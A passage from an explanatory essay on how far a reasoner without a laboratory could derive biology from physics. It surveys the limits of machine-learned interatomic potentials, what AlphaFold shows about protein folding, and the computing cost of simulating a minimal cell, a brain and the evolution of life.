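Many models have trouble with long-range forces. In UMA, atoms exchange information directly only if they are less than 6 ångströms apart (an ångström is 10^-10 metres). Four rounds of exchange extend this to about 24 ångströms, but only if there are atoms in between to pass the information along (Yan and Huerta, 2026, *Isothermal–Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS*). In an example from Wood and colleagues, the model treats a molecule 7 ångströms from a metal surface as if the surface were not there. Two ions with opposite single charges at that distance in a vacuum would attract each other with an energy of about 47 kilocalories per mole.

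In Meta's tests of molecules moved apart, an earlier small UMA model had an average error of 0.47 kilocalories per mole within 6 ångströms and 4.49 at greater distances. UMA-S-1.2 reduced the error beyond 6 ångströms to 0.74. Some other models calculate long-range electrical forces separately, with a formula from classical physics.

Changes in charge and spin are harder to predict. UMA-S-1.2 mispredicts the energy change by an average of 4.08 kilocalories per mole when a molecule gains or loses an electron, and by 5.69 when its number of unpaired electrons changes. Levine and colleagues found that larger models helped only modestly with spin and concluded that scale alone would not be enough. These errors matter for deriving life because respiration and photosynthesis pass electrons between metal atoms.

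Errors can be much larger when atoms have to cross an energy barrier. Creed and colleagues cite a benchmark in which errors in the barriers to atoms moving through a material reached 0.74 electronvolts, although the error in the system's energy was only 0.008 electronvolts. At room temperature, a barrier error that large changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 3 trillion. Training sets often consist mainly of arrangements near an energy minimum, but the rate depends on the highest-energy arrangement the atoms pass through. Adding distorted arrangements to the training data helps.

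Long simulations can also break down, because a small error moves the atoms into a slightly unfamiliar arrangement, where the next error may be larger. In the tests on the 149-atom crystal fragment, accuracy on new arrangements did not predict which models would remain stable. One model ran for a nanosecond without extra training, and another did so after its developers added 34 calculations for arrangements it was unsure about. The other three remained unstable, two of them even after about 100 added calculations. According to *UniFFBench* (2025), the speeds of the universal models it tested differ by a factor of 4, but their practical efficiency, which counts failed simulations against them, differs by a factor of more than 53.

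A simulation can also run smoothly and be wrong. In *Emergent Fatigue Dynamics from Foundational Interatomic Potentials*, Tan, Jasperson and colleagues (2026) simulated a crystal with a tiny flaw under repeated stress. A universal model had reproduced many of the material's ordinary properties well, but its estimate of the energy needed for layers of atoms to slip out of order was about one-seventh of a classical potential's. As a result, the simulated crystal deformed far too much.

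Machine-learned models can get even liquid water wrong. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *UBio-MolFM* that one universal model made liquid water expand almost to a gas, while UMA and another made it too dense. Their own model, trained partly on calculations for liquids, gave a density of 0.987 grams per cubic centimetre, close to the measured 0.997. But its water molecules moved about 18 percent too slowly, and a simulated cell membrane gradually thinned.

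Chemists often use a large model to train a smaller and faster one, which may fail where the large one would not. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Foundation-Model Supervision of Distilled Potentials for Million-Atom Molecular Dynamics*, found that average errors over a million atoms can hide failures in a few places. They used the large model to check every atom, which added little to the running time, and retrained the small model on the failures. This removed three quarters of the worst errors, but it brought the small model closer to the large one rather than to DFT. A reasoner without a laboratory could find many of the small model's mistakes this way, but not the ones that both models share.

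### Does the training use measurements?

OMol25's energies and forces all come from calculations. A reasoner with enough computing power could therefore produce similar training data and train a potential on it without measuring any molecule. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from measured protein structures.

In practice, some of these models depend partly on measurements. Skala's training starts with electron densities from B3LYP, the functional with three numbers fitted to measured energies, although Luise and colleagues do not use B3LYP's energies. A reasoner could replace these densities with ones from a functional with no fitted numbers. Creed and colleagues also describe models that chemists refined with measured X-ray spectra or the measured stiffness of materials, so those models are not derived from physics alone.

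People also use much of what they know about chemistry and biology to choose which arrangements to calculate. Levine and colleagues cut many of OMol25's biological fragments out of experimentally measured structures of proteins, DNA and RNA. They took other molecules from databases of drug-like compounds and built metal complexes from components that chemists had used in experiments. Huang and colleagues added fragments of proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had predicted. For heavy elements, *Expanding Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to 97 Elements Towards Nuclear Applications* (2026) includes nearly all known structures that experimenters have made.

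These choices greatly reduce the searching without changing the calculated forces. In 2012, Lars Ruddigkeit and colleagues listed 166 billion possible molecules with up to 17 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur and the halogens, not counting hydrogen. Calculating one arrangement of each would take more than 1,000 times as many calculations as OMol25 contains.

A reasoner would not need to calculate every arrangement of atoms, because different molecules contain similar groups of atoms. It could train several models on a small sample, run simulations, and calculate the arrangements on which the models disagree most. Meta's researchers did something similar when they used partly trained models to find new arrangements for OMol25. So a reasoner that had never seen a protein could probably build a good potential for proteins, though it would need more computation.

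However, a potential only predicts how atoms will move from a given starting arrangement. Huang and colleagues' largest simulation was of a potassium channel, a protein that lets potassium ions through a bacterium's membrane. They could simulate it because biologists had already discovered the channel and found its structure. A reasoner with the same potential but no knowledge of biology would not know to start from that arrangement of atoms.

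### How far is this from a cell?

The table compares the speed of several simulations. Where a source gives only steps per second, the speed shown is based on an assumed step of one femtosecond. The last row is a classical simulation mentioned in *Characterizing Machine Learning Force Fields as Emerging Molecular Dynamics Workloads* (2026).

| Simulation | Atoms | Hardware | Nanoseconds simulated per day |
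|---|---|---|---|
| UMA-S-1.2 (Wood and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1 GPU | 2.1 |
| UMA-S-1.2 (Yan and Huerta) | 47,000 | 8 GPUs | 0.16 |
| UMA-S-1.2 (Yan and Huerta) | 779,000 | 32 supercomputer nodes | 0.007 |
| UBio-MolFM (Huang and colleagues) | 108,964 | 1 GPU | 0.02 |
| Classical potential | 204 million | not stated | 35 |

DFT simulations are usually limited to a few hundred atoms. Learned potentials have increased that size by a factor of hundreds or more while keeping much of the accuracy, and their results can differ from those of classical potentials. In four of five simulations of the potassium channel with UBio-MolFM, the ions stayed lined up in direct contact, which never happened in ten simulations with classical potentials. The most comparable experiment suggests that water sits between the ions, but it probably observed a channel with fewer ions.

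The number of atoms is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a cell. JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers stripped to a nearly minimal set of genes, has roughly 6 billion atoms. Yan and Huerta cite a simulation of 20 billion carbon atoms, although its learned potential works only for carbon.

Time is a much greater obstacle. The bacterium takes about 105 minutes to divide, or 6.3 × 10^18 steps of one femtosecond each. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports that its model can move 100 million atoms forward by one step every second on one GPU. Even if the model could handle all the chemistry of a cell at that speed, simulating one division would take a single GPU about 12 trillion years.

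A million GPUs would reduce this to 12 million years if they shared the work perfectly. In practice they would not, because they have to exchange information at every step. When Yan and Huerta doubled the number of processors for a system of 4,000 atoms, each step took slightly longer. The steps also have to run in order, because each starts from the positions the last one produced. A computer that completed a million steps per second for the whole cell would still need about 200,000 years. Learned potentials greatly reduce the computation needed for each step, but every step still has to be computed.

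## What did protein structure prediction show?

AlphaFold, a learned model from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids without simulating how the atoms move as it folds. Some people take this as evidence that a superintelligence could work out biology from very little data. Others think AlphaFold succeeded because it had so much data.

### Sequence and shape

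Biologists first learned the shapes of proteins by measuring them. McDonough (2024), in *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*, recounts how John Kendrew spent more than two decades on the first three-dimensional model of a protein, finished in 1958. The protein was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its shape was irregular and gave no indication of how other proteins would fold. Measuring one protein's shape still typically takes a laboratory weeks or months.

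In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen showed that the sequence of amino acids can determine a protein's shape by itself. He unfolded ribonuclease, an enzyme with 124 amino acids, using chemicals that also broke the four sulphur bridges inside it. The eight loose sulphur atoms could have paired again in 105 ways. When he removed the chemicals, nearly all the molecules formed the right four pairs and the enzyme worked again. Dill (1997) explains that such experiments imply that the working shape of some small proteins is the one with the lowest free energy (a measure that accounts for random thermal motion as well as energy).

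A reasoner who knows the sequence of such a protein and the forces between atoms therefore has enough information to find the protein's shape, but may not be able to do the calculation.

### How a small bias removes Levinthal's paradox

By Levinthal's arithmetic, a protein chain with 100 links would need about 10^27 years to try all its shapes, but real proteins fold in seconds or less. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) showed in *Levinthal's paradox* that even a slight bias in the search towards the right shape resolves the paradox.

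In a comparison borrowed from Richard Dawkins, a monkey typing at random would need about 10^40 keystrokes to produce the 28 characters of "Methinks it is like a weasel". If each correct character stays in place once typed, a few thousand keystrokes are enough.

A protein's links don't lock in place like this, but wrong positions may cost energy. In the model of Zwanzig and colleagues, each of *N* links is either right or wrong. A right link goes wrong at a rate *k*₀, and a wrong link comes right at a rate *k*₁. There are *v* wrong positions for each link, and each has an energy *U* above the right one. The average time until all the links are right at once is roughly

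time ≈ (1 + *K*)^*N* / (*N* *k*₀), where *K* = *k*₀/*k*₁ = *v* e^(−*U*/*kT*)

Here *kT* is the typical energy of thermal motion, about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at body temperature. The table uses their values of 100 links, two wrong positions for each, and a billion corrections a second for each wrong link.

| Energy penalty *U* | *K* | Average folding time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | about 8 × 10^28 years |
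| 1 *kT* | 0.74 | about 390,000 years |
| 2 *kT* | 0.27 | about 1 second |
| 3 *kT* | 0.10 | between 1 and 2 microseconds |

With no penalty, (1 + *K*)^*N* is 3^100, the number of possible shapes in Levinthal's random search. A penalty of 2 *kT* reduces it to 1.27^100, or about 25 billion.

The model assumes that the right position for each link has the lowest energy wherever the other links are. Real links affect one another, and a random chain of amino acids may have no bias towards the right positions, so this result doesn't conflict with the proofs that folding on a grid is NP-hard. Still, *The Levinthal paradox* (Karplus, 1997) describes how researchers came to think that a bias towards the folded shape exists over much of the range of possible shapes. With such a bias, a protein can fold by many routes and doesn't need a special pathway.

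The table also shows that small errors in energy can greatly distort a simulation of folding. If a calculation underestimated the penalty on every link by 0.6 kilocalories per mole, which is within what chemists call chemical accuracy, a protein that folds in one second would appear to need hundreds of thousands of years.

### Folding proteins by simulation

A computer can imitate folding by following the atoms of the chain and of the surrounding water. Even fast-folding proteins take microseconds, which means billions of steps. David Shaw's research group in New York built a special-purpose supercomputer, Anton, for such simulations. (One of the scientists who used it for Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues (2010), *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*, was John Jumper, who later shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold.)

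In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues (2011) used Anton to simulate 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. The runs covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond each, and about 8 milliseconds in total. The proteins folded and unfolded more than 400 times. For eight of the 12, the typical folded shape differed from the measured one by less than 2 ångströms, little more than the width of an atom. The group identified the folded shape by sorting the simulated shapes into clusters, without using the measured structure.

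One of the proteins originally chosen was unstable in the simulation, so the group replaced it with another that has the same overall structure. The three least accurate shapes were all bundles of three helices, which may point to a small error in the simulated forces.

The simulations also support the idea of a bias. Even in unfolded chains, short stretches kept forming pieces of the correct structure for tens to hundreds of nanoseconds. The stretches that did this most often were usually the first to settle when the protein folded.

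The simulations used a classical potential, also called a force field, that people had adjusted to fit measurements, so they were not derivations from physics alone. In a 2011 talk about the work, Lindorff-Larsen said the group had compared several force fields with experimental data and picked one of the most accurate. However, the computer received no measured shapes of these proteins and no information about their evolution, so a roughly correct account of the forces was enough to find the shapes.

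A reasoner without a laboratory could try to replace the force field with a learned potential trained on quantum calculations, but present models are slow. UMA-S-1.2 simulates 2.1 nanoseconds a day for 1,000 atoms on one GPU, so a run of 100 microseconds would take about 130 years at that size. A small protein with its water has roughly 10,000 atoms.

Researchers have since folded more proteins by simulation, though mostly small ones. *Folding of Fourteen Small Proteins with a Residue Specific Force Field* (2014) reports several folding events for each of its 14 proteins. The simulations used replica exchange, in which copies of the protein run at different temperatures and periodically swap them, so that a copy stuck in a wrong shape can escape at a higher temperature. The paper also notes that Anton had folded ubiquitin, which has 76 amino acids, and a protein made of two chains. A typical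 human protein has around 400 amino acids. Larger proteins have more atoms and usually take longer to fold, so the computation needed rises quickly.

### What AlphaFold takes in

AlphaFold 2 relies on measured protein structures and on protein sequences. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that they trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of laboratory-measured structures covering about 100,000 different proteins. To predict a new protein's structure, AlphaFold 2 also needs the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. It searches for these in databases, the largest of which contains 2.2 billion sequences, many from microbes in soil and seawater. It can also use the measured structures of a few related proteins, if any exist.

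The related sequences help because they reveal which amino acids touch. Suppose the 12th amino acid in a chain has a positive charge and sits against the 47th, which has a negative charge. A mutation that makes the 12th negative pushes the two apart and may spoil the protein. A second mutation that makes the 47th positive repairs the damage. If we line up the sequences from thousands of species, we find many with positive at 12 and negative at 47, and many with the reverse, but few with the same charge at both. We can infer from this pattern that the two are probably neighbours in the folded protein, although 34 other amino acids separate them along the chain.

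Correlations can mislead, because if position 12 touches position 47 and 47 touches 80, then 12 and 80 will also tend to change together, even if they don't touch. By 2011, statisticians and biologists had methods that could separate most direct contacts from these indirect correlations. Enough true contacts narrow the possible shapes to roughly one.

AlphaFold 2 learns to make these inferences itself. It keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, and repeatedly uses each table to update the other. Part of the network compares amino acids in threes, since the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A final stage places every amino acid in space, and the whole process then repeats, starting from that result.

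The sequences are a record of evolution. Organisms with a badly folded version of an important protein tended to leave fewer descendants, so every surviving sequence is evidence about what folds well. AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on this evidence. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy falls substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available, while having more than about 100 adds little.

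### From the 2020 contest to the models of 2026

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and the entrants predict the shapes. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 received a combined score of 244.0 in the contest, and the second team received 92.1. AlphaFold 2 also needs little computing, taking about a minute on one GPU for a protein of 384 amino acids.

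AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind DNA, RNA and small molecules. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a newer rival, ESMFold2, which its developers say is better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins fit together. They used it to predict 1.1 billion structures. ESMFold2 builds on a protein language model, trained on billions of natural sequences much as chatbots are trained on text. This kind of model learns evolutionary patterns during training and relies less on searching for related sequences when it makes a prediction. Martin Steinegger, a biologist who worked on AlphaFold 2, wonders how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones, which the first ESMFold did not predict especially well.

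The most recent contest, CASP17, ended in Rome in November 2026. According to a Xinhua report by Mao and Yang (2026), a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including the shapes of single proteins. The team's system gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best results.

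General-purpose AI systems test more cleanly how much the data matter. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) asked 12 coding agents, programs that write and run their own software, to predict the structures of proteins from the 2024 contest within a time limit and without specialised neural networks. Each prediction was scored from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids were close to their true positions. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it. The agents scored nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 when a protein had a close relative of known shape, but less than half as much when a search found no such relative.

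Physics-based methods did not help the agents much. When the agents had two attempts at the same protein, a standard force field and a widely used scoring program called Rosetta were barely better than chance at identifying the more accurate one. A longer time limit might have changed this, since Anton needed long simulations to fold even small proteins.

### Did AlphaFold learn physics?

AlphaFold might have learned the physics of folding from its data. If so, AlphaFold would be a shortcut that works for any chain of amino acids, including chains that never arose in evolution.

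Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) argue in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that AlphaFold 2 learned something like an energy function, a score that is best for the correct shape. They think it needs the sequences of related proteins only to find roughly the right region among an astronomical number of shapes, and can then improve the shape without those sequences.

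They tested this with 133 proteins and thousands of candidate shapes for each, some nearly right and others badly wrong. They gave AlphaFold 2 the protein's sequence and one candidate at a time, with no related sequences, and used its confidence to rank the candidates. The ranking matched the true order with an average correlation of 0.925, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta's hand-designed energy function. AlphaFold 2 mostly failed to predict the same proteins' shapes from their sequences alone, so it could recognise a good candidate even when it couldn't find one itself.

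Roney and Ovchinnikov then searched for shapes that AlphaFold 2 would score highly. The search clearly improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins, but it sometimes got stuck on a wrong shape. They caution that the learned score is not a literal physical energy. It could rank shapes well for natural proteins and be useless for anything else.

Later tests suggest it does have limits of this kind. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced every amino acid that touches the ATP with glycine, the smallest one. This removed the positive charges that hold the negatively charged ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put the ATP in the same pocket. When the replacements were amino acids with bulky rings, which should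 have filled the pocket, two of the models still left the ATP inside it, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. Across a set of 285 proteins with bound molecules, more than half of AlphaFold 3's originally correct placements stayed the same after the binding site was removed.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced up to 70 percent of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing the replacements expected to do the most damage. With 40 percent replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. ESMFold's predictions changed after far fewer replacements. They compared each prediction with the same model's prediction for the unmutated protein, not with an experiment, so the test does not prove that any particular prediction was wrong. But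 they also introduced mutations that laboratories had shown to change the shape of 15 proteins, and AlphaFold 3's predictions mostly did not change in response.

Some proteins switch between two shapes without any mutation. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) generated more than 280,000 predictions for 92 such proteins, most or all of them probably in the training data. AlphaFold 2 and 3 together found both shapes for 32 of the 92, but for only one of seven proteins outside the training data. The confidence scores tended to be higher for shapes that nobody had observed than for the correct alternative. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* therefore proposes that AlphaFold 2 recognises patterns instead of using a learned energy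 function. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that newer models also tend to predict a single dominant shape.

AlphaFold's training explains much of this. Nearly everything in the Protein Data Bank is a folded protein, so AlphaFold had little chance to learn what an unfolded one looks like. Jumper and colleagues write that it predicts the structure most likely to appear in the data bank. It gives accurate shapes for some proteins that fold only around a haem group (the iron-containing part of haemoglobin), although its input doesn't include the haem. In an accurate simulation of the chain alone, the protein would not fold. AlphaFold predicts the useful, folded shape because its training data included similar proteins with their haem.

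The two sets of results are compatible. AlphaFold seems to have learned a score that works well for shapes natural proteins might take, including ones it has not seen, but becomes unreliable when the sequence is unlike anything that would survive in nature.

### What did AlphaFold vindicate?

Yudkowsky says he predicted in 2008 that a superintelligence could solve protein folding. People doubted that the problem was solvable, but AlphaFold 2, which is far less than a superintelligence, then solved it. Yudkowsky had considered protein folding the hardest step in a plan by which a superintelligence might build molecular machines. He had also claimed only that it could predict how proteins would fold if it designed them to be especially predictable.

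He was right that the NP-hardness of folding in general would not prevent useful predictions, and that a designer can choose easy cases. Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues had already done this in 2003, when they designed a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold unknown in nature. Its measured shape matched their design to within about 1.2 ångströms. But their method, too, used information from measured proteins.

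Critics answer that AlphaFold 2 solved an easier problem than the one debated in 2008. It predicts the structures of proteins that evolution had already selected for folding well, and it uses the sequences of related proteins to do so. Yudkowsky accepts that it left unsolved the harder problem of finding a protein that performs a given chemical task inside a cell. Protein designers have since made progress on parts of this problem. For example, ESMFold2's developers designed antibodies and other proteins to attach to chosen targets, and a high proportion worked in the laboratory.

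One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that folding must be fairly regular, because evolution could not improve proteins by small steps if changing one amino acid completely scrambled a protein's shape. This is a good argument, but it also supports the critics. Evolution requires closely related proteins to have similar shapes. That makes it easy to predict a protein's shape from its relatives, but it is much weaker evidence that the shape is easy to predict from the forces between the protein's atoms.

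AlphaFold 2 often predicts designed proteins well from a single sequence, because designers tend to choose simple, stable shapes. This contradicts the critics' claim that any method trained on natural proteins must fail on other proteins, though AlphaFold 2 does fail more often on damaged or shape-changing ones.

AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a learner with plenty of biological data can find shortcuts that looked out of reach, but weak evidence about what a reasoner could do with only the laws of physics. Anton's simulations are more relevant to such a reasoner, and they are encouraging for small proteins. The reasoner could also produce its own training data by simulation. If folding each of 100,000 small proteins took a millisecond of simulated time, and one machine could simulate 100 microseconds a day, 1,000 machines would finish in under three years. The reasoner would first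 need an accurate force field derived from quantum mechanics, and it would have to discover which sequences fold reliably, since most do not.

The reasoner could then predict the shape of many proteins from their sequences. But a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, and it would still not know which ones living things use.

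## What would it cost to simulate a cell, a brain or evolution?

A reasoner who wanted to know which proteins living things use could try to simulate the evolution of life. Nobody has attempted anything close to this, but chemists have simulated one very simple cell, and researchers have estimated how much computation it would take to simulate a brain or the evolution of brains.

### A cell with 493 genes

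JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a nearly minimal set of genes, is about 400 nanometres across. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) divides the cell into cubes 8 nanometres wide. The simulation records which large molecules are in each cube, but not the positions of the cube's roughly 50,000 atoms. At every step, a molecule may move to the next cube or react. The model contains more than 7,200 reactions. For small molecules such as sugars, it tracks only the average concentration in the whole cell.

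Simulating the first 20 minutes of the cell's life took 8 to 10 hours on one GPU, and the group simulated eight cells this way. A simpler version, which treats the cell as a well-stirred mixture, simulated a whole life cycle in about four hours. In 33 of 207 runs of the simpler version, the cell ran out of a molecule it needs to take in sugar, and stopped growing. Restoring one enzyme that the real bacterium lacks fixed this in the simulation, but as of 2022 nobody had tried it in living cells.

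By 2026 the group could simulate the full cell cycle in three dimensions, including division (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*). Each of the 50 runs took four to six days on two GPUs, according to the Science and Technology Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). The real cell divides in 105 minutes, so the simulation is 55 to 80 times slower. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that the length of the simulated cell cycle was, on average, within two minutes of the real one.

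This is an impressive result, but it is not a derivation from physics, because the model could not have been built without measurements. Thornburg and colleagues took the positions of the cell's 503 ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) from electron microscope images, and the numbers of most proteins from measurements of the real bacterium. Most of the reaction rates came from experiments on related organisms. They filled the gaps with statistical estimates and scaled the concentrations of many small molecules from those in *E. coli*. The 2022 paper gives no count of how many of its numbers were measured.

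The timing of DNA replication shows how much a single measurement can contribute. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, a follow-up to the 2026 simulation, uses a copying speed of 100 letters of DNA per second, based on experiments with a related bacterium. The chromosome is a ring of 543,000 letters, and two sets of machinery copy it in opposite directions. With each working at that speed, they finish in about 45 minutes, nearly half the cell's life cycle. A reasoner without a laboratory would have to calculate the speed from the forces between atoms.

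The simulation is also missing some of the biology. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that the group pushed the two copies of the chromosome apart with an artificial force, because biologists did not know how the real cell separates them.

Simulations that do follow atoms cover far less time. *Biomolecular interactions modulate macromolecular structure and dynamics in atomistic model* describes a 20-nanosecond simulation of 103 million atoms of a bacterium's interior, in a box 100 nanometres wide. The life cycle of JCVI-syn3A is about 300 billion times as long.

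### A brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimated how much computation simulating a human brain in real time would take. The first three rows of the table are its figures, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. The last row is a rough calculation that allows only one operation each time an atom moves.

| Level of detail | What the simulation follows | Operations per second |
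|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | when each neuron fires and which others it affects | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | the concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 |
| Atoms | the position of every atom | at least 10^41 |

The totals differ so much because a more detailed simulation has more things to follow and must update them more often. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with up to 10^4 connections each, or up to 10^15 in total. Updating 10^15 connections a thousand times a second takes 10^18 operations per simulated second. The same brain has about 10^26 atoms, whose positions must be updated every femtosecond, or 10^15 times a second. An atomic simulation therefore follows 10^11 times as many things and updates each one 10^12 times as often.

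The fastest scientific supercomputers perform a little over 10^18 operations a second. A million AI chips, each performing 10^16 less precise operations a second, would reach 10^22. Whether today's computers are fast enough to simulate a brain depends on which details matter, and neuroscientists do not yet know which ones do.

The estimate is lower if the program only has to match what the brain can do and need not work like a brain. For a 2020 Coefficient Giving report, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how much computation this would take. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be necessary.

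All these figures assume that the brain's wiring, or an equivalent program, is already known. A reasoner who starts from physics has neither. Even a human genome, at only 775 megabytes, is too small to list the brain's connections, which number up to 10^15. They form as the brain grows and learns, so the reasoner would also have to simulate a childhood. To get the genome, it would have to simulate evolution or find a shortcut.

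### The evolution of nervous systems

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They wanted to know whether engineers could produce artificial intelligence this way, so they counted only neurons and left out bodies, plants, microbes and weather.

There are about 10^19 insects alive. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, insects have 10^24 neurons between them. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. They assumed that nervous systems have been evolving for a billion years and that the engineers want to finish in one year, so the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life did. If one neuron takes *c* operations per simulated second, the computer needs

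10^25 × 10^9 × *c* = 10^34 × *c* operations per second

The simplest models of single neurons need about 1,000 operations per second, and the most detailed ones Shulman and Bostrom considered need about 10^10. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need only about one per neuron. These figures give a total of 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give the lower end as 10^31, but that does not follow from the numbers they list. Either way, they concluded that another century of progress at the usual rate would not provide enough computing power.

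They also thought that engineers could reduce this by perhaps 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. Much of evolution has nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that are always lethal. Engineers could test their creatures in a simple artificial world and select directly for intelligence.

A reasoner who wants to derive human beings can't use most of these savings. Engineers can ignore metabolism because their programs run on electricity, but a derivation of human beings has to include it. An artificial world designed to reward intelligence might well produce a clever creature, but we would have no reason to expect it to have hands, fear snakes or live in families. Simulating only our own ancestors would save far more, since before farming all the humans alive had fewer than 10^18 neurons, less than a ten-millionth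 of the total. But the reasoner would have to know in advance which animals those ancestors were.

### How many planets would it take?

Repeating the Earth's evolution once might not be enough to produce intelligence like ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life develop such intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does. Either way, any intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so the fact that it evolved on ours may be no evidence of how likely that was.

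Philosophers disagree about this. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you find that your room is one of the first ten. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so heads is a hundred times more likely than tails. If you also accept the self-indication assumption, your existence is itself evidence for the outcome with more people. This makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you see your room number, so once you see it, the two are equally likely.

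The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers like us. With the self-sampling assumption, we need other evidence. For example, octopuses can learn and use tools, and our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, so evolution has produced fairly clever animals more than once. But that ancestor already had a simple nervous system, and getting that far may have taken extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many of the ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not all of them.

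### Replaying life atom by atom

A reasoner that did not know which details matter could try to simulate them all. Life has existed for about 3.8 billion years, or 1.2 × 10^17 seconds, so simulating its history in steps of one femtosecond would take 1.2 × 10^32 steps.

To estimate the number of atoms, we can start with the 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells that Shulman and Bostrom report are alive today. At the density of the atom-level simulation described earlier, the interior of a cell as small as JCVI-syn3A contains about 3.5 billion atoms. Multiplying this by 5 × 10^30 cells gives about 1.7 × 10^40 atoms. If the number has stayed roughly the same, the whole replay takes

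1.2 × 10^32 × 1.7 × 10^40 ≈ 2 × 10^72 updates

This is a very low estimate. Most bacteria are larger than JCVI-syn3A, and the count leaves out plants, animals and the sea, which has about 10^47 atoms. The estimate also counts each update as one operation, though it would take thousands or more.

We can compare this with the physical limit on any computer's speed. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) starts from the quantum-mechanical theorem that a system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2*E*) of time to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Each operation requires such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2*E*/(πħ) operations a second. If we convert one kilogram of matter entirely into usable energy, *E* = *mc*² is about 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

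The table shows how long several replays would take on the million AI chips and on Lloyd's one-kilogram computer. The row for cells assumes that every bacterium needs as much computation as the 2026 simulation of JCVI-syn3A, and that each GPU performs 2 × 10^13 operations a second.

| What the replay follows | Total operations | A million AI chips | One kilogram at Lloyd's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
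| Neurons, in groups | 3 × 10^41 | 10^12 years | less than a nanosecond |
| Neurons, in great detail | 3 × 10^51 | 10^22 years | 6 seconds |
| Cells | 2 × 10^63 | 5 × 10^33 years | 100,000 years |
| Atoms | 2 × 10^72 | 6 × 10^42 years | 10^14 years |

The last column is optimistic because Lloyd counts simple operations on single bits, and multiplying two numbers takes many such operations. Nobody knows how to build such a computer. Its matter would be at about half a billion degrees, and someone would have to control every particle of it. Lloyd writes that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits.

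Energy is a more practical limit. An ordinary computer erases information as it works, and erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. Even if the atom-level replay erased only one bit per update, it would use the sun's entire output for about 5 × 10^17 years, far longer than the sun will last. A colder computer would use less energy, and in principle a computer can avoid erasing anything, but nobody has built a large computer that does.

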